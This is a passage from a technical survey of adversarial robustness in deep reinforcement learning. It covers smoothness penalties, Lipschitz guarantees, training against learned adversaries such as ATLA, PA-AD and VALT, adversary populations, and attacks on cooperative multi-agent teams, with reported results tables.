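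With a deep Q-network, a perturbation either changes the top action or has no effect. SA-DQN penalises perturbations that bring another action close to the top one, $a^*$, or above it:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(o+\delta,a)-Q(o+\delta,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

Once the top action leads by the margin $c$ under every perturbation, the penalty stops falling and training can concentrate on the task.

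### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues tested these agents on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, they ran five attacks on each agent and took the lowest reward. For Atari, they used ten-step projected gradient descent. Each entry below gives the average reward without an attack, then under the most damaging one. The DDPG entries come from the median agent of 11 training runs.

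| Task | ε | Ordinary training | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Two-legged walker, PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 0.075 | 3,302 → 606 | 3,068 → 1,609 | 3,128 → 1,202 |
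| Four-legged "ant", DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 → 142 | 2,186 → 2,007 | 2,254 → 1,820 |
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 → 92 | 1,000 → 423 | 1,000 → 1,000 |
| Pong, DQN | 1/255 | 21 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 1/255 | 34 → 0 | 34 → 24 | 30 → 30 |
| Bank Heist, DQN | 1/255 | 1,308 → 56 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The penalty helped in every task. In Pong, where Behzadan and Munir's retrained agents had still lost under attack, the regularized agents won every point. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the PPO experiments at least 15 times. Most regularized agents still did better under attack than the ordinary ones.

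Agents trained on attacked experience did badly in the same tests. The PPO hopper that spent half its training under attack scored only 174 with no attack, which means it had barely learned to hop. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attack used in its training looked for observations with a low estimated value, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such observations need not lead to bad actions. But the DDPG agents trained against a better-designed attack, and the DDPG hopper still scored just 41 under the most damaging attack, compared with 606 after ordinary training.

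The five attacks differed greatly in strength. Random noise lowered the ordinary PPO hopper's reward only from 3,168 to 2,915. An attack that searches for the largest change in the action lowered it to 1,505, and one called robust Sarsa lowered it to 779. In robust Sarsa, the attacker watches the fixed policy act, learns to estimate each action's value, and uses the estimate to find false observations that lead the policy to take low-value actions. The attacker trains this estimate to be smooth as well, because a jagged one gives misleading gradients.

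The hopper regularized with gradient search kept 85% of its reward against the attack that maximizes the change in action, but only 40% against the robust Sarsa attack. This makes sense because the penalty reduces the size of the worst change in action but doesn't account for its consequences, and a modest change at the wrong moment can still topple a hopper. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, which can plan over many steps, later did considerably more damage to agents regularized in this way.

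Of the two methods of finding the worst perturbation, gradient search gave better protection in all three PPO tasks, while convex relaxation did better in the Atari games. In Road Runner, the agent trained with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 under attack, compared with 20,400 for the one trained with gradient search. A possible reason is that a search is more likely to miss the worst perturbation in an image than in a short list of readings, while convex relaxation, when its upper bound is loose, penalises the policy for changes that no attacker could cause.

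### Smoothness as an aid to learning

The humanoid's reward rose even without an attack, and the gain held up over repeated training runs. A possible explanation comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), who used almost the same penalty in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, mainly to help agents learn from less experience. They argued that physical systems usually change smoothly, so similar states call for similar actions. Penalizing abrupt changes in action then narrows the search to policies that are more likely to be good.

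They added it to DDPG and to trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. For DDPG, they also tried smoothing only the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action, hoping this would make the policy smooth too. They trained ten agents per task for 500,000 steps each. On four simulated robots, the smoothed TRPO agents reached a higher average reward, with less variation between runs.

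Shen and colleagues also tested two of the robots with distorted observations. As the distortion grew, the smoothed agents' rewards fell more slowly than the unsmoothed agents' rewards, both with random noise and with computed perturbations. But the computed perturbations maximised the change in the action, which training had already reduced. The test shows that the penalty worked on new observations, but it gives little evidence of how the agents would perform against an attacker who looks for the perturbations that reduce reward the most.

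### Penalising only the changes that matter

SA-DQN treats every switch away from the top action as equally bad. Often it isn't. If two actions are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one the attacker makes the agent choose. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built this distinction into a method called RADIAL. For a deep Q-network, it computes upper and lower bounds, $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$, on the estimate for each action under any permitted perturbation. If $a$ is the action taken, each alternative $y$ adds

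$$Q_{\text{diff}}\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12Q_{\text{diff}}\big),\qquad Q_{\text{diff}}=\max\big(0,\,Q(a)-Q(y)\big)$$

The second factor measures how much the two actions' ranges overlap, with a safety margin. The first factor gives more weight to overlaps with much worse actions.

Suppose a Pong agent rates "up" at 1.0, "stay" at 0.98 and "down" at 0.2, and a perturbation can move each estimate by up to 0.3. The ranges for "up" and "stay" overlap almost completely, but the two actions are nearly equal in value, so "stay" adds only 0.02 × 0.59, or about 0.01, to the penalty. The range for "down" ends at 0.5 and the range for "up" begins at 0.7, but this gap is smaller than the required margin of 0.4, so "down" adds 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. With the same ranges, SA-DQN's penalty would depend entirely on "stay", even though choosing it would be harmless.

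For PPO, RADIAL instead raises the lowest probability that an attacker could make the agent give to actions that turned out well, and lowers the highest probability for actions that turned out badly. It does this because continuous actions have no separate ranges to keep apart. Both versions depend on the agent's own estimates of which actions are good, so if those estimates are badly wrong, the training protects the wrong actions.

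Oikarinen and colleagues computed their bounds with the interval method, which takes little computation. They report that RADIAL needed between a half and a tenth of the computation of Zhang and colleagues' methods, and that it held up better against perturbations up to five times stronger than in earlier work. They developed RADIAL and made this comparison themselves. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) later built on RADIAL and adopted the overlap penalty because it had done better than minimising an upper bound on the whole training loss.

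All these penalties apply to one observation at a time, although the damage from an attack builds up over an episode. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) presents WocaR, a method that estimates the total reward a policy would collect under the worst permitted attack and trains the policy to raise that estimate. This restores the long-term part of the SA-MDP equation, which a penalty on individual actions leaves out, without the computation needed to train an attacker. The paper compares WocaR with Zhang and colleagues' penalties, RADIAL and two methods that do train an attacker.

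### Limiting the slope of the network

A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Designers can aim for a small $L$ by penalising a network's gradient with respect to its input, which measures how steep the network is at the training observations.

Developers can also build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. A linear layer stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor, and common activation functions don't stretch it at all. The product of the layers' factors therefore bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Three layers with a factor of 2 each give a bound of 8, and rescaling every layer to a factor of 1 lowers it to 1. This bound holds for all observations, including those not seen in training, which a penalty on sampled observations can't ensure. However, the product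 can be much higher than the true constant, so rescaling may restrict the network more than necessary.

Smoothness can also help when the physics changes. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the slope of the critic but not of the policy. The method looks for the lowest-valued state within a small distance of the one the agent reached, and trains the agent as if it had landed there. This search can go in the wrong direction if the critic's values change sharply between nearby states, which the penalty discourages.

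The tests covered 121 simulated environments, with masses and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times their normal values. A four-legged robot earned higher rewards with the smooth critic than with the same method without the slope penalty when its weight was normal or lower and friction was normal or higher. For a pole on a cart, the results were mostly similar. The tests varied the physics and included no forged observations, so they don't show that a smooth critic protects against a sensor attack.

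Chen and colleagues also warn that too much smoothing harms performance on the task. A robot's foot hitting the ground changes its velocity almost instantly, so even the true value of a state may change sharply there. They therefore penalised the slope only near the states in the training data, with a low weight.

### How smooth a policy must be for a guarantee

A Lipschitz constant makes it possible to calculate a limit on the damage from the attacker's budget. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, proved such a limit as groundwork for a method for cooperative teams. They call a policy $L$-smooth if the sum of the absolute differences between its action probabilities in two states is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the attacker moves each observation by at most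 $\varepsilon$, then

$$\big|V_\pi(s)-V_{\tilde\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{2L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the policy under attack. The theorem doesn't require the environment to be smooth, and the attacker may change its rule from one step to the next.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit is 1,000. This is uninformative, because all values lie between −100 and 100, so no attack could lower the value by more than 200. With $L=0.1$, the limit is 100, which rules out losses between 100 and 200. In general, the limit is below the largest possible loss, $2/(1-\gamma)$, only when $L\varepsilon < 1-\gamma$.

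| Discount factor | Largest possible loss | Limit for L = 1 | Limit for L = 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

All rows use $\varepsilon=0.05$. The result is useful for tasks where only the next ten or so steps matter, but it quickly becomes less useful as the agent has to look further ahead.

Part of the problem is the way the limit adds up losses. In the argument with two parallel runs, the runs can split for the first time only once. Taking that into account, with $D=L\varepsilon/2$, gives

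$$\frac{2D}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma D)}$$

This bound never exceeds the largest possible loss. For $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 144 when $L=1$ and 40 when $L=0.1$. These values are better, but a policy that could lose 144 out of a possible 200 is still hardly safe.

It is also unclear whether a policy can be smooth enough for a guarantee and still do its task well. Bukharin and colleagues prove that smooth environments always have smooth policies that are nearly optimal, but the constant $L$ for these policies can be very large. In an environment with two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, where the reward and the transition probabilities each change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, their theorem guarantees a policy within 20 of the best possible value and with $L$ of about 1,400. A useful limit at $\varepsilon=0.05$ would require $L$ below 0.2. Much smoother policies may exist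 that are just as good, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

Some tasks also need abrupt decisions. A car heading straight for a post has to pass it on the left or the right, and a tiny difference in position may determine which is better. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and responds smoothly to position would have to steer straight ahead somewhere in between. A policy that picks a side at random could avoid this without being abrupt. Bukharin and colleagues accept that the best policy may not be smooth in such an environment, but they argue that abrupt policies are typically fragile, so a smoother one may still do better once something disturbs the observations.

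Regularization can work even when the theoretical bound is too loose to guarantee anything, because the bound is calculated for the worst case in every respect, where a single different action can turn the best possible future into the worst. But a walking robot that puts its foot down slightly off target can usually correct itself at the next step.

For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues' bound is even more pessimistic because the total variation distance ignores how similar two actions are. With one action component and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is informative only if the worst forged observation moves the mean action by less than about 2.5% of the policy's standard deviation. Such a shift hardly affects a robot that already varies its joint targets at random by far more.

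A smaller slope helps even without a guarantee. In the linear model of an attack, halving the weights halves the effect of every perturbation, so the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large to do the same damage. The regularized humanoid kept 92% of its reward under the strongest of the five attacks, even though its training did not force the distance below the 1% that the theorem requires.

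Discrete actions allow a stronger result. If no permitted perturbation can change the top action in any state, then $D$ is zero and the attack does not reduce the agent's reward, however long the task. Zhang and colleagues could verify this for every frame of their Pong test episodes, but for only 47.5% of the actions in Road Runner.

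## Training against an adversary that also learns

A smoothness penalty limits how much one false observation can change one action, but an attacker can plan over a whole episode. Suppose an agent comes to a junction. One road leads to a reward of 5. The other leads to a second junction, where one turn gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing. Without interference, the agent gets 10. Now suppose an attacker can reverse any of the agent's decisions. If the attacker prevents the best action at every step, it sends the agent down the first road, where the agent still gets 5. If the attacker plans ahead, it leaves the agent alone at the first junction and misleads it at the second, so the agent gets nothing. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a small decision problem of this kind to prove that preventing the best action at each step is not always the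 most damaging attack.

An agent trained only against short-sighted attackers may still be vulnerable to one that plans ahead. On the game-theoretic view, a designer should train the agent against the strongest opponent available. Because the agent's weaknesses change as its policy changes during training, the opponent has to keep learning too.

### The max-min objective

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the agent's network, $\phi$ the weights of the adversary's network, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ the agent's expected return when the two meet. The designer looks for

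$$\max_\theta\,\min_\phi\,J(\theta,\phi)$$

The inner minimum is the agent's return against the adversary that harms it most, and the outer maximum selects the agent for which this return is highest. An exact solution would give a lower bound on the agent's return against every adversary the threat model allows, which can include a compromised member of a team.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied this objective to simulated robots. They wanted policies that would work even when the real world differed from the simulator, and they argued that such differences act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. Their adversary therefore pushes on the hopper's foot, or on the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. At every step, both networks receive the true state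 and choose an action, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's.

Training alternates between the two:

1. Freeze the adversary, run a batch of episodes, and update the agent to raise its return. Do this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the agent, run new episodes, and update the adversary to lower that return, again a set number of times.
3. Go back to step 1.

In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the adversary learned to push a tilted pole further in the direction it was leaning. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more to stay underneath. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

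Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On four simulated robots, policies trained against an adversary earned a higher average reward than ordinarily trained ones, even with no adversary present, although the best hopper and the best swimmer were no better than the best from ordinary training. The adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robots' mass or the friction of the floor. They also did better against a new adversary trained on the finished policy, but that adversary was similar to the one used in training, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of interference.

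The maximum force corresponds to the budget $\varepsilon$. If it is too large, the agent fails whatever it does and learns nothing useful. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the agent, pushes too aggressively and makes training unstable. The paper's remedy is to score the adversary by the cost it causes divided by the sum of its squared pushes. Doubling every push then raises the score only if it more than quadruples the cost.

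### Learning the most damaging false observations

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, extended the idea from forces on the body to forged observations. Their starting point was the SA-MDP with the agent's policy frozen. To the attacker, the frozen policy is then just another part of the environment, and finding the best attack becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's action is the false state $\hat s$ that it shows the agent. The next state follows with probability

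$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. This is an MDP, so one attack is the most damaging in every state at once, and any standard algorithm can search for it. In practice, a neural network reads the true state and outputs a change to each reading, and the program cuts any change larger than $\varepsilon$ back to $\varepsilon$. The attacker needs no gradients from the agent's network, only the chance to run it many times and observe the rewards.

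Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when they describe the trained attacker, because a neural network may fail to find the best attack. The agent's reward under a learned attack is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case reward.

They attacked agents with ordinary PPO training and agents regularized with their own penalty from 2020. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes.

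| Task | Training | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| | Penalty | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Two-legged walker | Ordinary | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| | Penalty | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| Half-cheetah | Ordinary | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |
| | Penalty | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Four-legged "ant" | Ordinary | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
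| | Penalty | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

Earlier attacks could make the ordinary ant and half-cheetah stop. The learned attack made them run backwards, which is why their rewards are negative. The penalty still helped in every task, but the regularized walker lost 35% of its reward and the ant 41%. (The walker's 2,908 is higher than the 2,076 in the 2020 tests, so it isn't safe to compare figures across the two papers.)

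### Why the defender may need memory

Smoothness cannot remove every weakness. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small grid on which the agent has to reach a target and avoid traps. Its policy is an exact table rather than a neural network, so an attacker has no jagged function to exploit. The adversary can still send the agent into a trap repeatedly, just by reporting a neighbouring cell instead of the true one.

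On the grid, the agent can counter the attack by using memory. When the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent's problem is a POMDP. The observations are unreliable but still carry information about the true state, so an agent that remembers where it was and which way it moved can recognise that a reported position is implausible. A solver designed for POMDPs found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned nearly the full reward under the same attack. An adversary that applies forces doesn't create the same need for memory, because the agent still sees the true state after each push.

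Such solvers can't handle tasks as large as walking. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next, and alternated between training the agent and training the attacker. They call the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The agent and attacker each get one update per round, so the attacker is never fully adapted to the current policy. They also tried ATLA without memory, and with both memory and the smoothness penalty. For each setting, they trained 21 agents, attacked all of them in six ways, and reported the agent with median robustness. The table gives that agent's reward under the most damaging attack.

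| Task | Penalty only | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beat the penalty on the hopper and the walker, but by these figures it did worse than the penalty in all four tasks. Memory alone didn't help much either. LSTM agents with ordinary training still scored below zero under attack on the ant and the half-cheetah. The combination did best in all four tasks, and its agents kept between 54% and 84% of the reward they earned without an attack.

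The penalty seems to matter most for the ant, where an attacker can forge 111 readings, compared with 11 for the hopper. In the hopper, a stronger penalty could not replace training against the adversary. The regularized agent never matched ATLA at any weight Zhang and colleagues tried, and at the highest weight it earned a reward of only 1,436 without an attack.

### Splitting the attack into two parts

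An attacker network that forges the agent's observations must output 111 numbers at every step for the ant and 28,224 for an Atari game. PA-AD, a method by Sun and colleagues, reduces the learning problem to the much smaller space of actions, because a false observation can harm the agent only by changing its action. The ant has just eight motors, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects the direction in which to push the agent's policy. An "actor", which does no learning, then searches for a perturbation within the budget that pushes the policy that way.

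For a policy that always takes its top-rated action, the director picks an action and the actor uses gradients to find an image that makes the agent choose it. For continuous actions, the actor looks for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the director's target. The director handles the planning, so it can let the agent continue towards a trap and interfere only when the agent gets there.

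Sun and colleagues prove that an adversary divided this way can, in principle, do as much damage as an undivided one. At least one of the most damaging attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so a director that picks the right directions is enough. The proof assumes that the actor finds the largest push exactly, but a real actor has to approximate it. The actor also needs access to the agent's network, which a designer hardening the agent has but an outside attacker may not.

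PA-AD was much stronger than Zhang and colleagues' single-network attacker against ordinary deep Q-networks. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002 and the same amount of training for both attackers, PA-AD lowered the score from 21 to −21, while the single network left it at 20. In Road Runner, PA-AD lowered the score from about 46,000 to zero, while the single network left it at about 44,000. The single network was slightly stronger on the ordinary half-cheetah, which has only 17 readings to forge.

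PA-AD also did more damage to already hardened agents. Sun and colleagues then trained new agents in alternation with PA-AD. Each cell below gives the reward under the single-network attack, then the reward under PA-AD.

| Task | Penalty only | ATLA, memory and penalty | Trained against PA-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 1,076 / 856 | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 |
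| Half-cheetah | 3,028 / 2,512 | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2,511 / −1,296 | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 |

The ant from the previous table, which had seemed to keep 70% of its reward, kept 4% under PA-AD. This is a strong reason to treat a measured "worst case" as provisional until researchers have tried better attackers. Training against PA-AD recovered much of the loss in every task, but the resulting agents did slightly worse than the ATLA agents against the single-network attack.

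### Doing without a separate adversary

Alternating training roughly doubles the number of environment steps, because the agent and the attacker each need their own episodes. It also fits poorly with off-policy algorithms, which need less data because they reuse old experience. The attacker has to train while the current agent is held fixed, but an off-policy agent changes at nearly every step.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid the second learning process. Because the game is zero-sum, whatever is bad for the agent is equally good for the attacker. The agent already has a critic, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from each action in the true state. The value to the attacker of showing $\hat s$ is then

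$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Estimating it requires no extra episodes. But the critic must also account for attacks at later steps, so its training targets use the value of the next state under attack. Otherwise the attacker would again be short-sighted.

The method also has the attacker sample observations rather than always show the worst one. The attacker shows $\hat s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha)$, where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's estimated value when it acts on $\hat s$ in true state $s$. More harmful observations are more likely, and a smaller $\alpha$ brings the attacker closer to the worst case.

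Nakanishi and colleagues call this virtual alternating training (VALT) and built two versions on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions. VALT-SOFT trains a small attacker network directly on the critic's estimates. VALT-EPS mixes random noise with observations from a short gradient search. For comparison, they also built an SAC agent that trains in ordinary alternation with a separate attacker. They tested every agent against a range of attacks, including the single-network attacker and PA-AD. Each entry is the lowest average reward, followed in brackets by the millions of environment steps used in training.

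| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO, penalty | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| PPO, ATLA | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| SAC, ordinary | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| SAC, penalty | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
| SAC, alternating | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
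| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

VALT needed only about a twentieth to a seventh as many steps as ATLA, and in each task at least one version of it was more robust. However, the plain penalty was best on the walker with SAC and on the ant with PPO. Many of these rewards varied by more than 1,000 between episodes, so the smaller gaps mean little. The choice of learning algorithm can also matter as much as the defence. An SAC hopper trained without any defence withstood the attacks better than every PPO hopper.

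Some of the reduction in environment steps comes from SAC itself. Hardening still takes more computation than ordinary training. VALT-EPS runs a gradient search during its updates, and Nakanishi and colleagues found that the search took so much computation that they used plain random noise instead while collecting experience. VALT-SOFT replaces the search with a pass through its attacker network, which takes much less computation. Hardening also lowered the reward without an attack on the half-cheetah, from 10,985 with ordinary SAC to 6,027 with VALT-EPS.

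### Why the game is hard to solve

If the return were concave in the agent's weights and convex in the adversary's, there would be a saddle point, where neither side could gain by changing its policy, and standard methods could find it reliably. The return has neither property when the policies are neural networks, so these methods can fail.

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe a robot that has to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. Reduce this to two numbers between −1 and 1, the robot's sideways push $x$ and the wind $y$. The robot does best when the two cancel, and pushing takes a little effort:

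$$J(x,y)=-(x+y)^2-0.1x^2$$

Against a wind of $y=1$, the robot's best push is about −0.91, which gives a return of −0.09. The adversary's best response is to reverse the wind to $y=-1$, which lowers the return to −3.7. The robot then learns to push the other way, the adversary reverses the wind again, and this cycle can repeat forever. The safest choice is $x=0$, which guarantees a return of −1 whichever way the wind blows. The robot never settles there, because it gets a higher return against any single strong wind by pushing against it.

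An adversary that learns in small steps may instead get stuck. When the robot pushes with −0.91 against a wind of 1, any slightly weaker wind does less harm, so the adversary's gradient keeps the wind where it is. Only a jump to the opposite direction would do more damage. This is a local equilibrium, a point where neither side can gain from a small change. Training appears to have succeeded because the return is −0.09, but a wind from the other side would make the return about 40 times as negative.

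Vinitsky and colleagues found signs that simulated robots can overfit to the adversary they train against. Their adversary added its output to the agent's action, up to a quarter of the agent's maximum. They trained several agents from different random starting points, each with one adversary, and then swapped the adversaries between agents. Each agent did well against its own adversary and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same strength limit. The reward at the end of training was therefore a misleading measure of robustness.

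Nakanishi and colleagues' alternating SAC agent did worse than the plain penalty in three of the four tasks. They suspect this is because a sharp saddle point is hard to reach unless the agent and the attacker learn at well-matched speeds. They suggest that their softened attacker makes training more stable because training with it targets a different kind of equilibrium, in which each side favours its better options without always taking the best one.

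### Populations of adversaries

In the wind example, an adversary that picks north or south at random for each episode solves the problem. The robot's average return is then $-1-1.1x^2$, which is highest at $x=0$. Random gusts around a single adversary policy wouldn't have the same effect, because they would largely cancel out within an episode and the robot would never face a strong, steady wind from an unexpected side.

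Vinitsky and colleagues approximate this with a population of adversary networks, each started from different random weights. They draw one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in, while the agent learns from every episode. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can gain by pushing in a different direction. Agents trained with three adversaries performed well against adversaries from other training runs.

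The researchers also tested the agents on unfamiliar physics, using eight combinations of high and low friction on different parts of the body. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs. The last column is for agents trained with domain randomization of mass and friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
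| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population made a large difference on the hopper, a modest one on the half-cheetah and almost none on the ant. Domain randomization did better on two of the robots but failed on the half-cheetah, where the agent learned to do well only at low friction. These tests changed the physics, not the observations, so they don't show how a population would help against forged sensor readings.

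Vinitsky and colleagues found that robustness on the hopper rose with up to three adversaries and then generally declined. They kept the total amount of experience fixed, so each adversary in a larger population learned from fewer episodes and may have stayed weak. They say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for why populations help.

Drawing adversaries with equal probability also means that the agent optimizes its average return rather than its worst-case return. With ten adversaries, one that halves the agent's return lowers the average by only 5%. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) therefore concentrates on the few adversaries that currently do the most damage, and reports better results under disturbance than with Vinitsky and colleagues' uniform population. In a variant that updated every adversary in the group, the agent did poorly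 even against the worst of the adversaries it had trained with.

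## Robust training for cooperative teams

An attacker can make one member of a cooperative team act against the others. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can be enough to control the whole team's reward. They used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each unit is a separate agent. They trained an adversarial policy to pick harmful actions for the victim, then used gradients to compute false observations that would make the victim take those actions. Sun and colleagues later divided the work between their director and actor in much the same way.

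Kazari and Dán tested a more direct attack, in which the attacker controls the victim's actions. They trained a team of five units on a map called 2s3z with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and it won 96% of its battles. When they let an attacker control one of the five to minimise the team's reward, the team won none. A team trained specifically against that kind of attacker still won 75% of its battles with one unit compromised, so most of the damage to the first team came from how its other four units behaved, not from the loss of one fighter.

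Other tests on the same benchmark gave similar results. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that forging the observations of one unit in a team of five significantly lowered reward and win rate. The team had trained with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attacks cut the win rates of QMIX and MAPPO teams from 100% to below 15%. Units with forged observations still behaved fairly normally but stopped cooperating.

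A smoother policy can help an agent when an attacker forges its observations. If the attacker replaces the agent's actions instead, only its teammates can respond. They have to manage without its help and avoid being misled by it.

### A penalty for every agent

Bukharin and colleagues designed a method called ERNIE for both cases. Its main part applies the smoothness penalty from single-agent training to each member of the team, because their theorem limits the damage from false observations when policies are smooth. If $R_n$ is the largest change that a permitted perturbation of agent $n$'s observation can cause in its output, training minimises

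$$L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[R_n(o_n;\theta_n)\big]$$

where $L$ is the team's ordinary training loss and $N$ the number of agents. For four traffic lights, this adds four penalties, each computed from what one light observes. None of them measures what a changed action would do to the traffic at the other junctions.

The penalty can make training unstable. The program finds the worst perturbation, then holds it fixed while adjusting the policy to resist it. The next search may find a very different perturbation, which pushes the policy in another direction. Teams are already hard to train because each agent's learning changes the conditions for the others, and Bukharin and colleagues suspected that the penalty made this much worse.

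Their remedy is to treat training as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which the leader knows how the follower will respond. The policy leads and the attack follows. The attack $\delta$ is the result of a few gradient steps, and each step depends on the policy's weights $\theta$. The program can therefore work out how the attack would change if the weights changed, and include that in the policy's gradient:

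$$\frac{dR}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the attacker's perturbation as fixed. Suppose a policy multiplies a single sensor reading by $\theta$, the attacker changes that reading by $\delta$, and the penalty is the square of the resulting change in output, $(\theta\delta)^2$. The attacker starts at $\delta=0.1$ and takes one gradient step of size 0.25. With $\theta=1$, that step increases $\delta$ to 0.15. If $\delta$ is then held fixed, the gradient of the penalty with respect to $\theta$ is 0.045. But a larger $\theta$ also makes the attacker's step larger, which adds 0.03. The full gradient is therefore 0.075, and training with it pushes the policy more strongly towards smoothness.

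ERNIE's other penalty deals with teammates that misbehave. It uses the team's value estimate $Q(s,\mathbf a)$, where $\mathbf a$ lists the actions of all the agents, and penalises the largest change in that estimate when at most $m$ agents act differently:

$$\max_{\mathbf a'}\big(Q(s,\mathbf a)-Q(s,\mathbf a')\big)^2\quad\text{where }\mathbf a'\text{ differs from }\mathbf a\text{ for at most }m\text{ agents}$$

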